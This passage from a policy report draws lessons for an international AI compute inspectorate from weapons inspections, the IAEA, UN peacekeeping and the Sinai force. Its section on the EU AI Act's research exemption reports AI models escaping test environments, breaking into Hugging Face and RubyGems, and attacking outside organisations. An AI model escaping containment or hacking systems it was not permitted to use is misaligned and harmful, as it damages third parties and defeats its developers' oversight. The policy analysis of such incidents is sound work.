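A year later, *CIA aided Kosovo guerrilla army* (Walker and Laverty, 2000) reported that CIA officers had served among the monitors and had given the guerrillas training manuals and advice on fighting the army. When the mission left, many of its satellite telephones secretly went to the guerrillas. The American head of the mission, William Walker, said the CIA could have placed people in the group when it grew suddenly to 130 or more, but that nobody had told him.

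The evidence is weaker than in Iraq because it comes largely from unnamed agents, who linked the CIA most closely to a separate group of American observers that had arrived before the OSCE. The report also appeared only after Yugoslavia had obstructed the mission, so it cannot explain the obstruction. A retired British colonel told the UN war crimes tribunal (ICTY) that the monitors eventually gave up verifying weapons because they were repeatedly denied access. Still, Walker's answer shows how little the head of a mission may know about staff a government has chosen for him.

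### UNMOVIC's reforms

The Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999, with Blix as its head from the following March. Iraq kept it out for almost three years, which gave it time to recruit and train. The main changes were these:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Mostly their own governments | The UN, on fixed-term or short contracts |
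| Training | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for everyone |
| Intelligence | Close exchange with a few governments | One office received it, and none was to flow out |
| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| Staging post | Bahrain, including a US base | Cyprus |

The reforms had drawbacks. UNMOVIC kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, and few countries had people who knew how to produce biological weapons in bulk. UNMOVIC also conceded that governments expect something in return for intelligence, so the one-way rule may have discouraged some tips. The rule was not absolute, though. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC had probably let its sources know whether their tips led to anything.

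UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in Iraq over 16 weeks, from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. They covered 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. UNMOVIC found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but it did find 16 empty chemical warheads and, in a scientist's home, a collection of nuclear documents. It also determined that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles before the war.

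Governments gave Blix a long list of suspected sites. He said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* (June 2003) that these tips had led to finds in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. American searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion either. UNMOVIC's caution was therefore justified. Inspectors on loan from Washington or London might have found it harder to keep reporting that the evidence was inconclusive.

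Iraq never refused UNMOVIC access, though its officials still sometimes called the inspectors spies. The staffing rules do not deserve most of the credit for this access, since Blix himself thought Iraq had let the inspectors in mainly because American forces were gathering nearby. The reforms have therefore been tested only briefly, in a country facing invasion. The Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007, and plans to preserve its expertise failed, according to The Herald.

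### How the IAEA uses governments' intelligence

The IAEA has taken information from governments for much longer, and it has done best when its own measurements could confirm a tip. In 1992 its inspectors took samples at North Korea's Yongbyon complex. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, but the samples showed it had done so more than once. American satellite photographs then revealed two nearby sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 the agency showed the photographs to its governing board and demanded access to the sites.

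North Korea complained that the IAEA was acting on a hostile state's intelligence, and soon gave its first notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the IAEA had its own samples, and it did not adopt the conclusions of the United States, which had supplied the intelligence. American agencies later decided that North Korea had one or two bombs. Blix told Arms Control Today that the IAEA never said this.

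In Iran the agency depended more on documents. From 2005 the United States and other governments gave it papers that appeared to describe work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries and objected that it could not examine many of them properly, because the governments that supplied them would not let the agency hand over copies. In 2011 the agency said it had information from more than ten states and judged that information credible overall.

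Israel later stole part of Iran's nuclear archive and shared it with the agency. Israel also publicly named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, where inspectors found particles of processed uranium in 2019. The agency says it takes no government's information at face value and checks it all against other evidence, as it did at the warehouse.

Iranian officials have also accused the agency's inspectors of leaking the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated, and they repeated such charges around the time Iran suspended cooperation in 2025. The agency denies working for any government and says it protects confidential information. Iran has not offered proof that outsiders could verify. Yet the agency's restricted reports to its member states regularly reach journalists within hours. Strict rules for inspectors cannot prevent that, so an AI monitor would have to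 keep the most damaging details out of anything it sent to governments.

### Protecting AI secrets

An AI inspector could do more damage with stolen information than most weapons inspectors could. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Guards can search inspectors for drives, but no search will find a memorised training method that cuts compute use by a third. Scher and colleagues list leaks through verification among the risks of their draft agreement.

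Checks that reveal only whether a company complied would reduce what inspectors see, but the company would still have to trust the equipment and might not detect components hidden in it. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians handled the camera relays in Iraq for years without finding the antennas.

A host should therefore be able to do more than look at monitoring devices. It could completely dismantle a random sample. Suppose a monitor delivers 20 sensors, four of which contain a hidden transmitter. If the host dismantles five at random, it has a 72% chance of picking at least one of the four. It would still need engineers who can recognise the transmitter.

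### Tips about hidden sites

National intelligence agencies may well be the first to notice a secret data centre, because they can combine satellite pictures with intercepted messages and informants. A monitor that refused their help would miss sites it could never find by random selection, but if it accepted every tip, the best-informed governments would be able to choose its targets. A government could, for example, name a rival's most valuable laboratory just to get inspectors inside.

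Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that when people complained that the IAEA spent more time on Canada than on Libya, the agency replied that its inspectors were more like airport staff, who search everyone, than like police, who concentrate on high-crime areas. He came to think that some judgement about the whole country was needed too. An AI monitor could do both by setting aside a fixed share of its visits, perhaps a quarter, to follow up tips, and choosing the rest by lot.

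The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it holds, which goes against UNMOVIC's one-way rule. That may reassure the two powers, but it would make every inspector a source for both countries' intelligence services. The monitor could instead send each finding to all parties at the same time. A government that supplied a tip would then learn whether it was right, without getting anything the others did not.

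Visits based on tips can also expose informants. If inspectors turn up at an undeclared warehouse, the host will ask who told them. The monitor could protect informants by also visiting some large electricity users chosen at random. If only three of twelve visits in a year came from tips, the host could not safely infer from a visit that someone had informed. No inspectorate has tried this with data centres, and the owners of the nine sites chosen at random would have reason to complain about being inspected without suspicion.

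### Nationality, pay and the next job

Hammarskjöld's principle for early peacekeeping, quoted in *UN Peacekeeping and Ambiguity in Normative UN Norms* (Bardalai, 2022), was that the UN should not use units from permanent members of the Security Council or from countries with a special interest in the conflict. The UN made exceptions even during the Cold War, for British troops in Cyprus and French troops in Lebanon. Bardalai thinks the idea of neutral troops makes little sense now, partly because the permanent members have many of the best-equipped forces.

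The same difficulty would be worse for AI, because a strict version of the rule would exclude Americans and Chinese, among them many of the people best able to do the work. UNMOVIC's approach seems more practical. It recruited individuals from more than 50 countries and employed them itself, which made it harder for Iraq to accuse its teams of serving a single government. An AI monitor could also keep American inspectors out of Chinese sites and Chinese inspectors out of American ones.

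Host states will also want a say in who inspects them. In 2023 Iran used a right in its safeguards agreement to bar about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country. An AI agreement could let a host reject a few named inspectors each year, but not a whole nationality or anyone already on the way to a site.

Money may be a bigger obstacle than nationality. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, and already loses expertise as a result. A body with a hundred inspectors and the same limit would have to replace at least 14 a year, and more if companies hired people away sooner.

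The pay gap matters less for inspectors who count chips and check seals than for specialists who judge safety tests. Paying 50 of these specialists $600,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of a large data centre. Governments might still resist, because other international civil servants would ask why they earn so much less.

Even with high pay, an inspector who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to treat it leniently now, and a former inspector takes knowledge of the company's rivals to the new job. The usual remedy is a waiting period. Paying departing staff for a year in which they could not work for an AI company would add about 14% to the salary cost of someone who had stayed seven years, but 50% for someone who left after two. No inspectorate has tried such a rule where salaries are this high.

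### Local staff and whistleblowers

The staff most exposed to a host state's anger are usually its own citizens. In 2012 the UN and African Union mission in Darfur had 2,970 local civilian staff and 1,185 international ones. The local staff translated, knew the villages and did many of the interviews about abuses. Müller (2020), in *Protection of Civilians Mandates and 'Collateral Damage' of UN Peacekeeping Missions*, interviewed four who later found asylum in Britain.

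Security agents arrested one of the four interviewed refugees three times. The first time, in 2010, they beat him with gun butts and told him to leave the mission or die. A mission officer got him out the next day, but a colleague of another interviewee was held for more than five months. One interviewee also said that the government had placed loyal people on the mission's staff. Four interviews are too few to show how common such treatment was, but Müller found that the UN had no specific policy for protecting local civilian staff. Any monitoring body could adopt one before it hired anyone.

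An AI monitor would need fewer local employees than a peacekeeping mission, but it would rely on engineers and technicians inside companies to report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the few checks that are nearly ready for use, but their success depends heavily on how many people know about a violation and how afraid they are to report it.

The formula for random checks of a data centre's records can also estimate the chance that someone reports a hidden site. If 200 people know about the site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. It also falls to 18% if 200 people know but threats cut each person's chance to 0.1%, so fear can prevent reports as effectively as secrecy. The formula assumes that people decide independently, but one arrest could silence them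 all.

Hussein Kamel's case shows that a source can risk his life. He went back to Iraq in February 1996 after the government promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days. An engineer who reported a secret training run could face prosecution for espionage, particularly if the monitor passed the report to a rival government. The monitor would have to keep the engineer's name from every government, including those that fund it. The parties could also promise visas in advance to informants and local staff in danger, and to their families. One of the men Müller interviewed had to pay smugglers to take him from Calais to Britain in the back of a lorry.

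## What happens when monitors are given more tasks

A host admits monitors for a particular job. In peace operations that job has usually grown afterwards, and a host that dislikes one new task can obstruct the whole mission. An AI monitor that began by counting chips would soon face pressure to expand, because governments care more about what a company does with its chips than how many it owns.

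### How mandates grow

Much of the growth comes from the way the UN writes mandates, as Chen explains in *Managing Peace Operations* (2025). Before a mission, officials survey the country's problems so broadly that the Security Council receives a long list of tasks. Specialist offices at headquarters lobby for their own subjects. The Council's elected members, who serve two-year terms, often pick a theme and press for it in every mandate, a habit critics compare to decorating a Christmas tree. These members copy the wording from earlier resolutions.

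The budget process makes this worse. General Assembly committees approve new posts most readily when a mission begins, so planners request all their staff at once, including people for work that cannot start yet. Later the mission adds posts for new tasks and tends to keep the old ones. In 2010 Ellen Margrethe Løj, who led the UN mission in Liberia, asked the Council for "implementable mandates rather than politically correct ones". In 2015 a UN panel called for fewer and better-sequenced tasks. Chen doubts the Council's incentives will change and suggests missions pay other UN agencies to do some of the work.

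### The Force Intervention Brigade in Congo

In November 2012 a rebel group called M23 captured Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo, and the UN peacekeepers there did not stop it. Four months later the UN Security Council added a Force Intervention Brigade of about 3,000 soldiers to the existing mission. Its resolution condemned M23 and several other groups by name and ordered the brigade to "neutralize" armed groups, alone or alongside the Congolese army. Longobardo (2024), in *The MONUSCO Force Intervention Brigade at 10*, takes "neutralize" to mean destroying or permanently dismantling them. The mission's other troops could already use force to protect civilians under threat, but the brigade was allowed to attack armed groups first.

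In August 2013 UN helicopters, artillery and infantry supported an army offensive against M23, which gave up in November. Rwanda had also come under heavy foreign pressure to stop helping the rebels, so the brigade was not solely responsible for their defeat. The next operation, against a Rwandan Hutu militia, stalled in early 2015 when the government appointed generals with records of abuse and the UN declined to take part. Later offensives failed to eliminate another group, the Allied Democratic Forces. M23 resumed fighting in late 2021 and recaptured Goma in January 2025.

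The brigade also changed the peacekeepers' legal position. The law of war protects peacekeepers as civilians while they take no direct part in hostilities, and attacking them during that time is a war crime. Soldiers who regularly mount offensives lose that protection and may lawfully be attacked. But the brigade wore the same blue helmets as the mission's other troops and answered to the same commander. Lawyers disagree about whether only the brigade became a lawful target or the mission's whole military force did, though its civilian staff kept their protection. In December 2017 attackers overran a base at Semuliki and killed 15 Tanzanian peacekeepers from the brigade. The Secretary-General called the attack a war crime, which is correct only if the Tanzanians still counted as civilians.

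Longobardo finds that the brigade never used force against government troops, although a 2016 UN report attributed 62% of alleged human rights violations to state agents and 38% to armed groups. In his view, the brigade respected only one of peacekeeping's three principles, the consent of the government. That consent made the brigade reluctant to confront the army.

### Mali from mandate to exit

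The Council created the UN mission in Mali in April 2013. A coup and a rebellion had split the country the year before, and French troops had just driven Islamist groups out of the northern towns. The first mandate already included tasks as varied as helping the state return to the north and protecting cultural sites. The Council added the task of supporting a peace agreement in 2015 and called for a more "proactive and robust" posture in 2016. In December 2017 it told the mission to supply fuel, rations and medical evacuation to the G5 Sahel force, in which Mali and four neighbours fought jihadist groups. In 2019 it made central Mali a second priority. Over the same years the ceiling on troops and police rose by only a fifth, from 12,640 to 15,209.

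UN staff also told the French army where jihadist groups were. Some argued that this made the UN a party to the conflict (Duursma, Bara and colleagues, 2023, *UN Peacekeeping at 75*). More than 300 peacekeepers died in ten years, over half of them in attacks. Much of the force ended up protecting its own bases and convoys.

Meanwhile, the mission's human rights staff investigated the army the mission was helping. In June 2018 they concluded that Malian soldiers serving in the G5 force had executed 12 civilians at a livestock market in Boulikessi. The elected government at the time complained little and let the mission stay.

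Officers seized power in Mali in August 2020, and fighters from the Russian company Wagner arrived around the end of 2021. When the Council renewed the mission's mandate in June 2022, Mali's ambassador said his government would not guarantee free movement for human rights investigations without its prior agreement. In February 2023 Mali expelled the mission's human rights chief. On 12 May the UN Human Rights Office published the mission's findings on the massacre at Moura, which investigators had never been able to visit. Mali accused them of spying because they had used satellite pictures. Five weeks later its foreign minister told the Council to withdraw the mission without delay. Gregory and Sharland note that even the mission's strongest supporters had to acquiesce. The Council gave the mission six months to leave.

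The timing suggests that the Moura report prompted Mali's demand that the UN mission leave, but the mission had reported on the army for years before anyone asked it to go, so critical reporting alone is a poor explanation. Mali's new partner, Wagner, also changed the government's calculations, since it would fight jihadists without publishing anything about the army. Wagner's presence cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Central African Republic hired Russian fighters from 2018 and kept its UN mission for years afterwards.

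The added tasks probably hurt the mission indirectly, because with each one the UN promised more security than it could deliver. Mali's leaders had never objected to help against jihadists and complained that the UN gave too little of it. By 2023 many Malians saw the mission as a failure. The government could turn to Wagner instead, and the Moura report gave it a reason to break with the UN. One case cannot establish how much each of these factors mattered. But a narrower mission with the same human rights staff would still have had to report on Moura, so fewer tasks might only have delayed the break.

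### Narrow mandates and massacres

Some peacekeeping missions with few tasks have done worse than the one in Mali. In April 1994, about 90 Belgian soldiers of the UN force in Rwanda were guarding a school in Kigali where some 2,000 people had taken shelter. The soldiers left to help evacuate foreigners, and militias killed most of the people left behind. The Council did not explicitly instruct the force to help protect civilians until after it had withdrawn most of the troops, and by then few governments would send more. In Bosnia, the Council told peacekeepers to "deter attacks" on towns such as Srebrenica without making clear whether to defend the towns by force.

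Statistical research also supports ambitious missions. Duursma, Bara and their co-authors cite multiple studies, using different methods, which find that peacekeepers reduce violence against civilians and that larger deployments reduce it more. In the best-known study, from 2013, political scientists Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon estimated that raising a mission from no troops to 8,000 would cut expected civilian deaths in a conflict from 106 a month to fewer than two. They found no such benefit from unarmed observers. Estimates like these are uncertain because the UN does not send troops at random. It often sends them to the worst wars, which would hide part of their effect, but it may also send them once the worst fighting is over, which would exaggerate it.

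These studies measure the number and type of peacekeepers much better than the number of their tasks. A large mission can have a short mandate. The mission in Mali had a long mandate and too few people to carry it out, a mismatch that Duursma and colleagues describe as a general problem. For an AI monitor, the equivalent of more troops would be more inspectors and sensors at each site. That would be a good reason to pay for better chip counts before asking the same staff to judge models as well.

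### How the IAEA widened its inspections

Host states have sometimes agreed to expand an inspectorate's role. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site its inspectors had visited regularly. They had missed it because the agency's standard agreement limited routine inspections to nuclear material that a state had declared.

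The agency first made fuller use of its existing powers, for example by taking swabs for traces of uranium in rooms that inspectors could already enter. It drew up a new legal text, the Additional Protocol, for anything beyond those powers, and its governing board approved the text in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts and certain research. Inspectors can ask to see further locations at 24 hours' notice, or give two hours' notice for other buildings on a site they are already visiting.

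The protocol binds only states that accept it. More than 140 have brought it into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times when relations with the West worsened. The agency's one mild form of pressure is that it will not certify that a country has no undeclared nuclear material unless the protocol is in force there.

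Adding inspection powers through a protocol that states can refuse is slower than the Security Council's method and leaves gaps where they matter most. But a state that accepted the protocol cannot say the inspectors invented the extra powers, and a state that refused it still has to accept the original inspections. In Mali, the UN's tasks came as a package, and when the government rejected some of them, the UN lost them all.

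### What an AI monitor might be asked to do

A chip-counting monitor would probably receive requests to take on other work after the first serious accident or scandal:

| Added task | New access it would need | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether models are safe | Models and test results | Experts disagree about which tests are adequate |
| Reviewing algorithms | Code and interviews with researchers | These are the companies' most valuable secrets |
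| Checking military use | Classified sites | Armed forces will not show rivals their systems |
| Policing content | Models' answers and users' conversations | Governments disagree about what people may say |

Monitoring content would be the worst task to add, because there is no common standard for the monitor to apply impartially. Safety testing is the strongest candidate, since the monitor cannot tell from a chip count whether a model is dangerous.

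Each added task also puts the original one at risk. Suppose each task has a 10% chance per year of provoking a host into closing its sites, independently of the others. A monitor that only counts chips would have a 90% chance of keeping its access through the year. With the four additional tasks, that chance would fall to 59%, and losing access would end the chip count too.

A monitor that never changed would have a different problem, because compute thresholds go out of date. Suppose the parties set a threshold of 10^25 operations, just low enough to cover today's largest training run. If the largest runs keep doubling in size every six months, they will be 64 times as big in three years, and many second-rank companies will have crossed the threshold. At the rate of efficiency gains that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could by then match today's largest model with one twenty-seventh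 of the threshold amount of compute.

The right correction therefore depends on the threshold's purpose. Belfield wants it to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems, which on these figures would take a 64-fold increase. A treaty meant to keep a particular dangerous ability under supervision would have to cut it 27-fold. If the founding text did not state the purpose, every revision would reopen the argument over what the threshold is for.

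### The EU's research exemption

The scope of the EU's AI Act may be too narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covered these tests.

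The dispute is about Article 2(8) of the Act. In the text held by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the article exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Act's preamble explains the exemption as a way to protect innovation and the freedom of science. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that hacks a real company is plainly operating in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins.

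The European Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there was no clear consensus on this, because the AI Act is product legislation built around when a product goes on the market.

By OpenAI's own account, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš, who notes this in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), argues that the EU AI Act may still cover models a company never releases. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) presents an analysis under which internal use falls under the Act unless the model exists solely for scientific research. If that is right, the Commission's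 authority depends on how a company uses a model internally, so a regulator might need the company's records to find out whether it has the right to demand them.

Reporting rules have similar gaps. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the requirement may not cover future incidents. OpenAI had already failed to file a required report after its models escaped in May and reached RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

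Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings might open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). According to that report, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument succeeded, it would mean more work for a small office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

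An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by basing its scope on the amount of compute used. A training run above the threshold would count whether the company called it research, testing or a product. Model escapes need a separate rule, which could require a report whenever a model reaches a system its developer had no permission to use.

### Rules for changing the scope

The advantage of building a mandate in stages, as Belfield proposes, is that inspectors can show they handle chip counts properly before they ask for more. But a host that dreads the second stage has a reason to make the first one fail. The parties could fix a date for each new stage and let a host postpone it once if it publishes its reasons, so that obstructing one stage would not delay the next.

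Set procedures for revising technical details have worked in several places. The IAEA's board can amend the Additional Protocol's lists of activities and equipment on the advice of an expert group, with changes taking effect four months later. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold to reflect the state of the art, and a developer whose model crosses it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Such procedures can still be slow. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months to add that family of nerve agents to the treaty's control lists. If the compute used in the largest AI training runs doubled every six months, it would grow about 22-fold in that time.

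An AI agreement could update its threshold by a published formula every six months unless a majority of the parties objected. Changing 10^25 to another number is a technical revision, as is adding a new type of chip to the list. New kinds of work should not be added this way. Asking inspectors to review algorithms or content would change what states had agreed to, so each state should have to accept it separately, as with the Additional Protocol. Between the United States and China, the extra powers could take effect only when both had accepted them.

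Expiry dates have a poor record in UN peacekeeping. The Security Council created the Congo brigade for one year, "on an exceptional basis", and then renewed it every year from 2014 to 2023. It set up its Cyprus mission for three months in 1964 and was still renewing it sixty years later. Expiry dates can also end useful work. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a preventive mission in Macedonia, four weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. An AI agreement should therefore put expiry dates on added tasks but make the basic chip count permanent. To prevent routine renewal, an added task should lapse unless an outside review finds that it has been useful and the hosts agree to continue it.

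The last option is to give monitoring, judging and enforcing to separate bodies. The chemical weapons inspectorate partly did this when it split fact-finding from attribution. The IAEA's inspectors report what they find, its board of governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations, and the Security Council can impose sanctions. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission all three roles, so a company answering its questions knows the answers may lead to a fine.

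Separating monitoring from enforcement slows the response to violations. Iran's hidden enrichment plant became public in August 2002, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's board didn't find Iran in breach until September 2005, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. An AI agreement could require each step to be completed within days, though governments might still miss the deadlines.

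Hosts may also ignore the distinction between gathering findings and acting on them. In Mali, the UN Human Rights Office in Geneva published the Moura report, but the government punished the mission in Bamako, whose staff had investigated. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach, relying on the agency's reports, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency's director general of preparing the ground for the attack, although the board's member governments had voted on the finding.

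## Monitoring states that can block the monitor

Mali and Iran could shut monitors out, but neither could veto a Security Council resolution or withhold a large share of the UN's budget. The United States and China would be an AI monitor's two most important hosts, and they could deny it access, veto resolutions and withhold much of its funding. Sceptics therefore doubt that the UN's lessons from Darfur or Mali would help an inspector at a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

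### The sceptics' case

The UN has never sent a peace operation to the territory of a permanent member of the Security Council. Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman found in 2003 that the larger a government's army was, the less likely the UN was to send peacekeepers to its civil war. Most hosts needed troops, money or recognition from abroad, which gave the UN what little leverage it had.

The two AI powers, the United States and China, pay 22% and 20% of the UN's regular budget and together cover about half the cost of peacekeeping. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If both refused to admit the monitor, it could inspect only the remaining tenth of that computing power.

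Powerful states also write exceptions for themselves. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also the Security Council's five permanent members, and they admit inspectors only to civilian sites they choose to offer. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow a host state to refuse a challenge inspection, but a year after joining it, the United States passed a law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

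Proof of a violation would not help much either. The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council, but the United States or China could veto any action there. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Any of the five permanent members can block a UN Charter amendment that would remove its veto.

One good counterexample is the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, which monitored the destruction of the American stockpile until it was completed in July 2023. China has also admitted its inspectors to chemical plants and to places where Japan's army abandoned shells in the 1940s. But in 1985, long before the chemical weapons treaty existed, Congress had ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed, so the inspectors were checking something the United States already wanted to do. A limit on AI training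 would require states to give up more than the chemical weapons treaty did.

### What Washington and Beijing say

American officials have repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the US would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, urged countries to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the US rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day Kratsios warned the Council that even dialogue must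 not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

China sounds much more willing. At the same meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony", and China called for technology companies to submit to public oversight (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In a speech on 24 November, Fu called the UN the main channel for governing technology and opposed "technological barriers" and the use of a technological lead to interfere in other states' internal affairs (People's Daily, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

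In these statements, China does not offer to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It risks little by supporting a UN body while the United States refuses to have one, and if the Security Council ran the body, China could veto its work. Beijing could also cite Fu's remarks on sovereignty to oppose an inspection it disliked.

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted common rules and a global mechanism under the UN. About twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for a global oversight body two days earlier, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Those countries could fund and staff an inspectorate but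 could not give it access to most of the sites that matter.

### How strong states have closed monitors

Russia has ended three monitoring bodies in the past decade by refusing to renew them. In 2015 it voted to create one of them, the joint UN-OPCW investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, its ally. On 24 October 2017 it vetoed an extension. Two days later the investigators reported that Syria's government was responsible for releasing sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. In November Russia vetoed two more extensions, one of them for only 30 days.

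The OSCE mission in Ukraine, which published its findings almost daily, needed all 57 member states to agree to its renewal every year. Russia closed a smaller OSCE mission at two Russian border crossings in September 2021, five months before it invaded Ukraine. It blocked the main mission's renewal in March 2022. Most of the international monitors had left by then, but the local staff could not leave so easily. A court in Russian-held Luhansk later sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison for treason.

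The third body was a UN panel of eight experts that had reported on violations of the sanctions against North Korea since 2009. By early 2024 it was examining evidence that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while 13 Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. In one of the panel's last reports, panel members who had travelled to Kharkiv identified debris there as part of a North Korean missile.

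The timing in Syria and North Korea suggests that Russia closed the monitors because of their findings, although Russia said that they were biased and that the North Korea sanctions were out of date. In Ukraine, the invasion is enough to explain the closure. All three monitors were legally vulnerable because their mandates ended unless Russia agreed to extend them. The sanctions on North Korea, by contrast, have no expiry date, so they remain in force, and Russia cannot repeal them without American, British and French consent.

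A large contributor can weaken a monitor without casting a vote, by not paying its dues. By the end of 2025 member states owed the UN's regular budget a record $1.57 billion, and the United States owed most of it. In October 2025 the UN began planning to withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers from nine missions, and the following January Secretary-General Guterres warned that the regular budget could run out of cash by July. A member that owes two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but it keeps any vote or veto it has in the Security Council.

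### The Sinai force

Egypt and Israel avoided a veto by setting up a monitoring force outside the UN. Their 1979 peace treaty called for UN monitors in Sinai, but the Soviet Union and most Arab governments opposed the treaty, and in May 1981 the president of the Security Council said its members could not agree to send any. The United States had promised in writing to arrange a substitute. That August, Egypt and Israel signed a protocol creating the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), which began work on 25 April 1982, the day Israel finished withdrawing from Sinai.

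The treaty divides the border region into four zones and limits the forces in each. In the zone nearest the Suez Canal, for instance, Egypt may keep one division with up to 230 tanks. Israel may keep four infantry battalions on its side of the border. A small unit of American civilian observers checks these limits at least twice a month, by road and from the air, and must make an extra check within 48 hours if either side asks. The MFO reports violations to the parties and does not publish them.

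Egypt, Israel and the United States each pay about a third of the cost, recently around $25 million a year, and countries such as Japan and Germany add smaller sums. About 1,100 soldiers from 14 countries serve in the force, more than 400 of them American. The director-general, whom both parties must accept, has always been an American, and the military commander must have a different nationality.

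To prevent a repeat of 1967, the treaty also barred either party from unilaterally asking the monitors to leave. The protocol applied the treaty's rules on monitors to the new force.

The force has stayed in place for more than forty years because both parties benefit from it, as well as because of the clause. Israel gets early warning of an Egyptian build-up, and Egypt gets confirmation that Israel is keeping to its own limits. Egypt also receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, which in practice depends on the peace. When the United States considered shrinking its contingent in 2002, 2016 and 2020, both parties objected. They also adjust the limits by agreement. Israel has let Egypt send extra troops into Sinai to fight Islamist groups, though in 2025 it complained that Egypt had exceeded what they had agreed.

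The most useful feature for an AI monitor is that the two states under inspection control the force and pay most of its costs, so neither can complain that outsiders imposed it. The American role is the hardest feature to copy. The United States paid both parties to keep the peace and put its own soldiers between them, and no third country could do the same for the United States and China.

### Eleven states without a right of entry

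After Russia closed the North Korea panel, eleven governments set up their own, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024. Its members are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries. Its first report, in May 2025, covered the arms trade that Russia's veto had kept the UN panel from investigating, including at least 100 ballistic missiles and up to nine million rounds of ammunition that North Korea sent to Russia in 2024. Its second report, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

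The team can pool its members' intelligence and publish quickly, and no outsider can veto its reports. But it has no UN mandate, so it cannot call on other governments to answer its questions, and the Council does not receive its findings as the UN's own. The old panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert, which made its conclusions harder to dismiss. Russia calls the new team illegitimate. Its eleven members are the United States and American allies, so a government that distrusts Washington has little reason to accept its findings.

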